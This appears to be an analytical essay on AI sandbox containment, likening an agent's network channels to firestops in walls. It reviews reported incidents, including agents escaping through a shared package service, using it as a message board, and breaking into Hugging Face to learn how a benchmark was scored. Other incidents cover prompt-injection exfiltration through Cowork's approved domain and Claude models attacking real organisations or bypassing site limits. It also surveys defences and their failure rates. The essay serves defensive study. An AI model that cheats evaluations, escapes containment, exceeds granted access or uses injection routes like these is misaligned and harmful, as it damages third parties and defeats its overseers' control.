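| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and cuts off network access |

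During the repair, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the service it knew to be vulnerable and limited the kinds of request agents could make. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Agents were back on the internet about 35 hours later, so the failed attempts had not shown that the repair worked.

OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate flaw that was also previously unknown. As Anderson warned, repairing known flaws can leave others in place. Only one day passed between the repair and the restart, which left little time to look for them.

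The agents did damage outside the test, running their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories. They were mainly trying to cheat on ExploitGym, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored.

### What "tested and validated" could have meant

In its August 26 blog post, OpenAI wrote that it "had tested and validated this sandbox". The company's published accounts don't describe those tests or identify who ran them, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests covered the package service.

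Some of the sandbox's other defences did work. On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. A test of the network controls could therefore have given an accurate result without covering the package service. Evaluators left a similar gap when they rated Windows NT without its network connection.

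A certificate for Artifactory as a product might not have helped either. OpenAI, not JFrog, chose to use a shared credential and to connect many sandboxes to one copy of the service, so a certificate would have had to cover the service as OpenAI had set it up. Even then, an outside laboratory might have missed the unknown flaws, which the models found only after using a lot of computing power.

The demands on the closure also changed over time, which doesn't happen with a fire wall because fire doesn't learn from earlier gaps. Some of the agents that escaped in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were open. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of that model's training runs. A test with an earlier version of the model could therefore have been out of date by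 July.

The choice of tasks mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, so a rating based on easy tasks could make a sandbox look stronger than it is.

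*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said OpenAI had relied on a fixed assessment of the model's intent, made when the test began. He thinks staff should reassess a long task whenever the agent gains a new ability or tool. By that reasoning, a listing would state which models and tasks the tester used, and its result would be treated as uncertain when either changed.

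### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before July 19. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. After the June 27 alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run.

The people in charge of the response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. A better closure might have prevented the problem, but the warnings also failed to reach anyone who would act on them. A listing can fix that only if it comes with rules about what the owner must do when a closure fails.

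Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own systems and came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since many agents openly discussed what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

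### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

Anthropic's account from May 2026 describes a smaller failure with a simpler cause. Cowork, the company's desktop agent, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which it needs to work. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send the user's other files through this connection to a stranger's Anthropic account.

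The virtual machine and the other standard isolation software worked, but a proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed. It checked each request's destination, found the address on the allowlist and let the request through, as its designers intended.

A single web address can offer many functions to many customers, but the designers had thought of the allowlist as a list of places. Cowork needed the API to run its model for one user, and the same address also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything the agent can do at that address.

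An allowlist entry can also grant more access over time. If the company behind an approved address adds a new way to share files, every sandbox that permits the address may get the new function without anyone editing the list. A reviewer who later reads only the list won't see the change, because the entry is the same.

A useful test of this opening would therefore have to try different functions and accounts, not just check that the proxy blocks unlisted addresses. Anthropic's repair similarly adds a proxy inside the virtual machine to check that each API request belongs to that user's session. The check happens there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customer requests.

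Anthropic doesn't report how long the route was open or whether anyone used it to steal files. Its customers would have had trouble noticing, because the virtual machine that contained the agent also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but this doesn't let them watch events as they happen.

Anthropic concludes that builders should be wary of custom components, because standard ones have survived more attacks. Its own record supports this, but OpenAI's main failure was in a commercial product that other companies also use. Whether a component was built to resist attack probably matters more than how common it is. Engineers design virtual machines to contain hostile programs, but they design package services mainly to deliver packages.

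A sound closure can also fail because it acts too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that checks must also cover startup would have prevented this. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

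### An internet connection that nobody had recorded

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

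In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In these cases the opening had no closure to defeat, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the opening existed. Anthropic writes that checking all the internet routes before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem. Such a check is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a package service. A tester could have started by trying to load a public web page.

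The sentence about having no internet access made things worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first mainly blamed this confusion, but in a September assessment it put more of the blame on the models. It found that they had tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real, and that some had taken reckless actions to complete their task. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended.

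The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched more broadly, through roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other incident as serious. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, so they are more like one repeated mistake than four independent failures.

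### Openings that worked as intended

Sometimes an agent misuses internet access that its owner meant to give it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet in a test and reported on August 4 that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions there.

OpenAI had a similar problem in May. Some of its research sandboxes had web access through a service with central controls. Agents used this service to create a repository on Hugging Face, using credentials that other people had accidentally made public. The service was meant to give agents access to internet content, but it also let them change things on other people's sites.

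In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token. It had also used outside web services to get around limits in its own fetch tool, another example of transitive access. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than its earlier incidents.

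In most of these cases, the problem was what the agent did with a connection it was allowed to use. When Claude submitted the form, the connection carried a web request, as it was supposed to. A closure could have blocked all form submissions, but that would also have stopped the agent from booking a table or signing up for a newsletter. To block only the wrong forms, the closure would need a way to determine what each form was for and whether the user wanted it sent.

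### How the failures bear on the proposal

The cases where the boundary clearly failed support two parts of the proposal, that the owner should know every opening and that each closure should have passed a test for its particular use.

| Opening | Did the owner know about it? | Earlier testing | Who noticed, and when | Part of the proposal it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service as a way out | Yes | OpenAI "tested and validated" the sandbox but gives no details | An internal team in late May; after the repair, a monitoring tool 11 days after the new escape | A test for that use |
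| The same service as a message board | Not as a link between agents | None described | An internal team, about two weeks after the first note | Knowing every opening |
| Cowork's approved domain | Yes, but not everything it allowed | None described for file uploads to other accounts | An outside party; Anthropic gives no length of time | A test for that use |
| Internet access in Irregular's exercises | No | No adequate check of internet routes | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Knowing every opening |

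In two of the four rows, a complete inventory of openings would have been the easiest protection. Someone would have had to check what each sandbox could reach and who else could reach the same services, but no new laboratory or standard would have been needed. In the other two, the owner had already listed the opening but was wrong about what could pass through it, so listing it gave no protection.

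None of the reports mentions an independent listing for the opening that failed, so these cases don't directly test the idea. Outsiders noticed the Cowork problem and the Hugging Face intrusion, which gives it some indirect support. But two companies were involved in the exercises built by Irregular, and neither checked the connection carefully enough to find that it was open. A second organisation helps only if it has the specific job of testing the opening and knows what the owner expects.

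### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first removed openings. On July 20 it denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment. It also blocked their access to the package service, and later removed the service from that environment. These measures slowed research, but OpenAI could take them without first finding every flaw in the service.

OpenAI then began to restore some access under stricter rules. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a controlled service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks. Each workload must also run behind two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers.

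The second layer should help if it doesn't share the first layer's flaws, but both layers might still permit the same outside service. In July the network controls blocked direct traffic but allowed traffic to the package service, so a second set of controls with the same exception would have let the agents out too. To address this problem, OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can still reach.

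The company is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its sandboxes. It argues in its technical report that checking security once isn't enough, because small, apparently unrelated changes can together open a gap. This is a good argument against a listing that lasts for years without a new test.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It then added a monitor that can block an attempted escape before the action runs. In a review of recent internal tests, it found no cases where a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

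Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone verifies its configuration before every evaluation.
- The only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the credentials for it stay outside the sandbox.
- Before the evaluation, the partner asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
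- The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not do, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it what is impossible.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run.

The escape attempt is the part most like a furnace test, because it exposes the sandbox to the same model it will have to contain. It is still weaker evidence than two hours in a furnace. A model that fails to escape during a trial may succeed in one of the thousands of later runs, and Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason. The partner also tests its own sandbox, so the result isn't independent.

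These rules leave one connection open, and it is the same kind as the one that failed in Cowork. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox removes one danger, but the closure still has to check which functions the sandbox can use and whose account it is using.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic went further after the October cases and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Both laboratories therefore began by removing openings, which makes sense because each additional opening adds another chance of failure. This is easier in a test than in a product, because an evaluation can often run on stored web pages, but Cowork can't run without its connection to Anthropic.

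### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The published incidents come from two companies that keep detailed records, searched them and chose to publish what they found, so they are not a random sample of sandbox failures. A company that kept no records, or never searched them, would have nothing to report. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first pass missed an incident.

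In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. This isn't the failure rate of Anthropic's sandboxes, because it leaves out runs in which a connection was open but the model never used it or used it harmlessly. The runs were also cybersecurity exercises with reduced safeguards, in which the models had instructions to attack something, so an office assistant would probably cause this kind of incident much less often.

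Even the independent review had limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company, and their scope excluded OpenAI's response to the incident. METR received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, and it reports that OpenAI was open with it. But METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

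Failures at permitted openings may be especially likely to go unreported. A break-in often leaves damage or strange activity. But Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions make an agent send data through an approved connection, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

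## Experiments on defences for AI tool and network channels

Experiments can produce failure rates, which incident reports can't, because researchers who attack their own AI agents know how many attacks they launched and how many got through. They have now published figures for several kinds of closure. None has a rating that a sandbox's owner could look up and rely on, as a builder can with a two-hour firestop, but one recent method comes fairly close.

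### Fixed rules before each tool call

One simple closure is a program that checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs. For a payment tool, the policy might list the permitted recipients and a maximum amount. The program contains no language model, so the same call always gets the same result, and no one can use persuasive text to get an exception.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check of this kind. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and its limits. The agent's runtime must get a decision before every tool call and refuses the call if the policy service is down. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with most tool calls.

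Uchibeke's company, APort, tested the check in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, which accepted any recipient and large amounts, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. None of the 879 attempts under the strictest policy succeeded.

The permissive policy is a useful baseline because it shows how well the model protected the money by itself. In about a quarter of the attempts, the model never requested a transfer.

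The result for the strict policy is less informative. Uchibeke describes the policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, which makes it more like a blank wall than a door. But the paper also mentions transfers to approved recipients, so it is unclear exactly what the policy allowed. Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate payments the agent could still make.

The check also evaluates each call separately, so a limit of $100 per payment wouldn't stop an agent from sending $100 fifty times. A planned version would keep running totals. An attacker who controls the runtime can skip the check, which is a real danger in agents that run everything at a single level of trust.

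Uchibeke also cites two similar systems. PCAS, which enforces written policies with a reference monitor, raised compliance from 48% to 93%. ceLLMate, which filters the web requests of browser agents, blocked all 12 simulated prompt injections in its test and added 7–15% to the time taken.

### Tracking where data came from

A fixed rule can check an email's recipient, but it usually can't check whether the address came from the user or from a stranger's web page. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. The labels stay with the data as the agent uses it.

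The best-known design of this kind for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a weather forecast to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes:

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the address, fetches the forecast and sends the email.
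2. The other model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't make it call one.
3. An ordinary program runs these steps and labels the address as coming from the notes.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy check uses the labels to decide whether this data may go to this address.

A hidden instruction in the notes could still supply a false address, but it couldn't add a step that reads the user's other files. The policy check might then catch the false address, because its label shows it didn't come from the user.

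Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The guarantees come from the design, so they also cover attacks that nobody tried, as long as the labels and policies are right. Such guarantees are close to what Anderson wanted in 1972.

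Some attacks remain possible. A malicious web page can still make a summary of that page false. The agent's behaviour can also leak information. For example, if the agent fetches a certain page only when a private message contains the word "yes", the page's owner learns something about the message.

Somebody also has to describe what each outside tool does with data. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that these descriptions take a lot of work to write and are hard to keep up to date.

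### Analysing a tool's code

Adam and colleagues get part of this description from the tool's code. An analysis program reads the code without running it and lists every effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or contacting a network. This can reveal effects that the tool's own description omits. In one example, a tool described as only saving files also sends usage statistics to an outside server.

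Code analysis can show that a tool writes files but usually not which ones, because the model chooses the file name later. The researchers therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the details when the tool runs, for example whether the file is in the user's project folder. The analysis program then confirms that every effect is wrapped.

They tested a prototype on one MCP server in three situations. In one, the agent saved a secret key in the wrong folder. In another, the tool reported its usage while the user was working on confidential code. In the third, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project, a harmful combination of two steps if the file contained a key. Each situation had a harmless version and a harmful one, and the researchers replayed the same saved conversations against four kinds of protection:

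| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox did badly because one rule had to cover every situation. It blocked a settings-file change that the user wanted and allowed the key to leak. Six cases chosen by the designers can show that the method works in principle, but not how often it fails.

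The method also needs the tool developer's cooperation and proof that a remote server is running the code the program analysed. The prototype controls web access by domain, so it can't distinguish reading a social media post from writing one. Cowork's allowlist had the same weakness.

### Safety certificates calculated from logs

The method that comes closest to a rating is a filter between a model and its tools, with a calculated limit on how likely the agent is to do something irreversible during a task. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, call the filter a shield and build it as follows:

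1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation. For a file system, these include whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation for a change.
2. The engineers list the possible results of each kind of tool call.
3. A program uses logs of past tasks to estimate how often each result occurs. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the program assumes the worst result on the list.
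4. The program calculates the highest chance of harm that any model could cause within a set number of calls.
5. It removes permitted calls until that chance is below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

The calculation assumes the worst choice at every step, so the limit applies to any model behind the shield, even a malicious one. An owner can therefore replace the model without redoing the calculation. This would suit AI companies, which release new models every few months.

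Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. One shield had a certified limit of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%, so the limit was correct but conservative. They then built shields from 200 fresh sets of logs, and the true risk stayed within the certified limit every time.

They also built a simulated file system and collected logs of 4,000 tasks from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method that took the logs at face value certified zero risk, but a simulated adversary caused harm every time. The new shield stopped the adversary while forbidding only 4.2% of possible combinations of situation and action.

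Finally, they tested the same shield with seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small open-weight language models each run at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete important logs and email them out. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers without the shield, and was zero for all of them with it.

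The shield barely interfered with useful work in these tests. The largest model, run with no randomness, completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the shield. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because after the shield blocked a premature change, the model went back and got the confirmation it had skipped.

The weak point is the engineers' list of possible results, because the guarantee fails if the list leaves one out. For OpenAI's package service, someone would have had to list "an agent in another sandbox reads this file" as a possible result of saving a file. The certificate also stops applying if the environment, the tools or the permissions change. The certificate could support a good rating for a small, stable channel but would be much harder to apply to open web access.

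### What 150 clean runs can show

Even without the calculated certificate, 150 episodes with no failure are some evidence of safety. Suppose a closure fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

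(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 150 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/150, or 2%, which is the figure that Baheri and Wei report. The table applies the same reasoning to the other clean records, using the exact equation where n is small:

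| Test | Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate's simulated injections | 12 | 22% |
| Attacked episodes for one controller | 39 | 7.4% |
| All episodes for one controller | 150 | 2% |
| Contest under the strict policy | 879 | 0.34% |
| All seven controllers together | 1,050 | 0.29% |
| Trials needed to show one in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Trials needed to show one in a million | 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

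For an owner worried about attacks, the 39 attacked episodes matter more than the full 150, and they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 14. Pooling all seven controllers reduces this upper limit, but only for their average failure rate, and one controller could be several times worse than the average.

Three million trials may be feasible, since 1,000 computers could finish them in about two days if each trial took a minute. But the rule assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the trials. Every attacked episode in this experiment used the same hidden instruction, and we would learn almost nothing about attacks that use a different one by repeating it three million times.

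### Why the number of attempts matters

A defence's failure rate against single attempts can understate the risk from an attacker who can make many. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to what they had learned succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

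If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time. The measured figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because some of the benchmark's targets resist nearly every attack while a few are much easier, or because 0.1% is rounded. Either way, a rating of "0.1%" would mislead an owner whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers. Anthropic has since released newer models, so current rates may be different.

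The type of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have reliably stopped this attack.

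Human approval isn't a dependable closure either. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky action, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the 93% isn't an error rate, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention as they saw more requests. It later added an automatic check, which catches about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

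Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published ones. Chhabra and colleagues report, for example, that adaptive attacks got past eight defences against prompt injection half the time. Clear instructions can help when the model itself is the problem. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) put Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Simple measures, such as stating the sandbox's rules, reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96%.

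### Flaws in MCP servers

An owner who wants to list a channel also needs to know what is on the other end of it. Kraishan (2026) surveyed MCP servers in *Same Name, Different Server* by downloading the entire public registry in August 2026. The registry contained 21,643 servers, and source code was available for 14,353 of them. A program searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a security flaw, without running any of the servers.

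The program found a high-severity problem in 11.1% of the servers. Kraishan then checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The most common serious problem was accepting network requests without checking who sent them. Popular servers were only slightly safer than obscure ones, so an owner can't rely on popularity instead of testing.

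For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched 11 public sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 working MCP servers on the internet and ran security tests on 414 of them. He found 68 vulnerabilities that he could confirm and report. The sample wasn't random, and it left out servers that run on users' own computers and those that refused his requests. The excluded servers may well be more secure.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. He sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated", but many use other methods, such as a fixed password or key. In the one scan where he counted servers that let anyone use their tools without a credential, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

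### Servers that change after approval

A server can also change after somebody has tested it. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had changed their description or destination silently, keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases the server's address moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. Many of these moves may be harmless, such as a switch to a new hosting company.

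*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked changes in a registry for 89 days. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) summarises a study by Bharti, apparently the same one, in which descriptions were ever rewritten for only 8.6% of 19,099 servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn more than half of the original individual tools by the latest version.

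| Survey | What it followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with more than one version, published over about a year | 51.1% changed what they advertise |
| Bharti, in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* | 19,099 servers for 89 days | 8.6% rewrote their descriptions |
| *MCPEvol-Bench* | Original tools, up to the latest version | 32.5% modified, 22.1% withdrawn |
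| *MCPEvol-Bench* | Remote servers for 12 weeks | Share working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| Padilla | 464 live servers for three days | 41.6% no longer reachable |

The figures of 51.1% and 8.6% are more compatible than they look. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version, which couldn't have changed by this measure. It falls to about 21% as a share of the entire registry. Kraishan's figure also covers a longer period and counts changes to packages and addresses as well as descriptions.

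These figures could miss the most important changes, because the registry doesn't record what a server's tools do. A developer can change a tool's behaviour without changing its entry. An inspector who rechecks only the servers with a history of changes will also miss some changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* recommends tying each approval to the exact content that somebody reviewed and checking every server regularly.

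*ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that tests a tool again just before the agent uses it. The check sends the tool a known request and compares the answer with the one it gave at approval. In a test with 16 tasks, using servers that turned malicious after approval, the check reduced the share of corrupted tool calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. A malicious server could try to detect the known request and return the expected answer. Some legitimate tools, such as one that reports the current weather, also give different answers at different times.

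### What a furnace provides that these tests lack

The AI experiments above each used their own attacks, tools and definition of failure, whereas laboratories all test firestops with the same temperature curve. Nobody can therefore tell from the results whether CaMeL is safer than a shield. Shared benchmarks, such as AgentDojo and Gray Swan's, make comparison easier, but a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers have trained their models or tuned their filters against it.

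Testers could keep inventing new attacks, but then the test would be harder to repeat. A contest attracts different people each time, and a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. Adam and colleagues got repeatable results by replaying saved conversations, but a saved conversation can't adapt when a closure blocks it. As a compromise, a test could set the attacker's number of attempts, time, computing power and knowledge of the closure, but leave the choice of attacks open. Two teams with the same resources would still get different results, so a laboratory would need several teams to find out how much the results vary. ASTM hasn't measured this variation for its furnace test either.

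The experiments also have no agreed pass mark. Baheri and Wei chose limits of 10% for their grid and 5% for their file system as demonstrations. If a real closure just met the 5% limit, an agent that did 20 tasks a day could cause irreversible harm about once a day. That would be unacceptable for a company's main database but might be tolerable for a folder of temporary files.

A pass mark for AI channels would also need to require a minimum amount of useful work because, as Baheri and Wei point out, a shield that stops every task at the first step always has a certified risk of zero. Firestops don't need such a minimum, since the pipe carries water whether or not the seal works.

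## A trial listing for one AI channel, and where the fire rule stops fitting

Computer scientists borrowed from building codes before there were AI agents to contain. In *A Building Code for Building Code* (2013), Carl Landwehr argued that forty years of research had taught people how to write reliable and fairly secure software, but few developers applied the lessons. A building code turns such lessons into rules that builders can follow and inspectors can check.

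In *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, Landwehr likened the software that society depends on to a medieval firetrap, with security staff as its firefighters. He also thought network firewalls were misnamed, since their purpose is to let traffic through. He considered them more like fire doors, which people too often leave propped open.

He didn't discuss AI agents or the seals around pipes. Applying the firestop rule to an agent's channels extends his idea, and he isn't to blame if it fits badly. Another comparison with buildings is mainly about the wall. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard likens Guillotine, a proposed sandbox with no network connection and hardware-enforced limits, to the containment structure of a nuclear power plant.

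### What Landwehr's workshops produced

In November 2014, forty people, including device developers, regulators and security researchers, met in New Orleans to draft a building code for medical-device software. According to *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda For Medical Device Software Security* (Landwehr, 2015), they set out to write rules for implementation and leave the architecture to others, because most attacks exploited programming mistakes rather than design faults.

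Each rule in the draft states what it requires, which flaws it addresses, what a developer needs to follow it and what an outside evaluator needs to check it. One rule, for example, recommends programming languages that make a common class of memory errors impossible. An evaluator can check this by recompiling the program.

The draft has headings for keeping a device working safely during an attack and for restoring it afterwards, but nobody proposed rules for either. The participants also left open who would decide whether a product complied and how to treat third-party software. They had no plans to maintain the code themselves. The draft gives no evidence that its rules work, partly because the quality of the evidence varied so much from rule to rule.

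A second workshop drafted a code for the software that runs power systems. Landwehr and Valdes (2017), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda for Power System Software Security*, report that this code added tests with random inputs, heavy loads and deliberate faults. It also required a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product with its version and source. The participants had first considered a broader rule about "layered, traceable assurance", but they couldn't word it so that an inspector could check it. They accepted software sandboxes as a way to separate components, but noted that a sandbox might need extra evidence of its strength.

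Landwehr's slides for a 2013 talk, *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, list several limits of the comparison that came out of a group discussion. Software is more complex than a building and changes faster, and the cost of compliance is hard to share fairly. Another set of slides, *Moving forward with DIS and the Building Code*, suggests coping with the pace of change by specifying goals more than mechanisms and asking for concrete evidence. A listing for an AI channel could do the same by reporting what a closure achieved in a test and leaving the design to the vendor.

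### A draft listing for a package proxy

Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem behind the OpenAI incident is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. A listing should help them do that, at least for one opening at a time.

The example below is for a package proxy, a package mirror that checks each request before it fetches anything. The product, the test and all the numbers are invented.

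| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Sandbox it fits | A virtual machine for one coding task, with no other network connection and no passwords or keys inside |
| Version and settings | Proxy 4.2, one version of Linux and one settings file, each with a digital fingerprint |
| Permitted functions | Downloading any of 2,000 approved packages, up to 50 per task; no uploads, searches or new folders |
| What the proxy may reach | The download address of one public package site, which the laboratory did not test |
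| Sharing | None; each sandbox has its own copy, which the owner deletes after the task |
| Attacker in the test | The strongest model the laboratory could get, with reduced safeguards and full knowledge of the proxy; three teams, 3,000 attempts, $50,000 of computing |
| Result for entry | The proxy's scanner caught 46 of 50 malicious packages that testers had planted |
| Result for leakage | No files or messages got out, but the choice of packages can reveal about 550 bits per task |
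| Result for unauthorised action | None in 3,000 attempts |
| Crash or restart | All traffic stops until the settings pass a check; this worked in 200 forced crashes |
| Void if | Anyone changes the version or settings, connects a second sandbox, puts a key inside or uses a stronger model, or if someone finds a serious flaw in a listed component |
| Expires | 90 days after the test |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so an owner can check that the installed software is the software the laboratory tested.

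The entry for versions includes the operating system because the proxy depends on it. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left a flaw unfixed in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw had been public for weeks, and a listing for the package software alone would not have covered it.

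The listing should also describe the permitted functions in more detail than a list of addresses. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a gym agent whose permissions restricted which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. The coalition recommends tying each action to a person, a resource and a set of conditions. The laboratory should try to upload something even if the proxy appears to be read-only. In a post on AI safety and security, Alderson criticises OpenAI for assuming that blocking one type of web request at the proxy would stop agents from writing to the internet.

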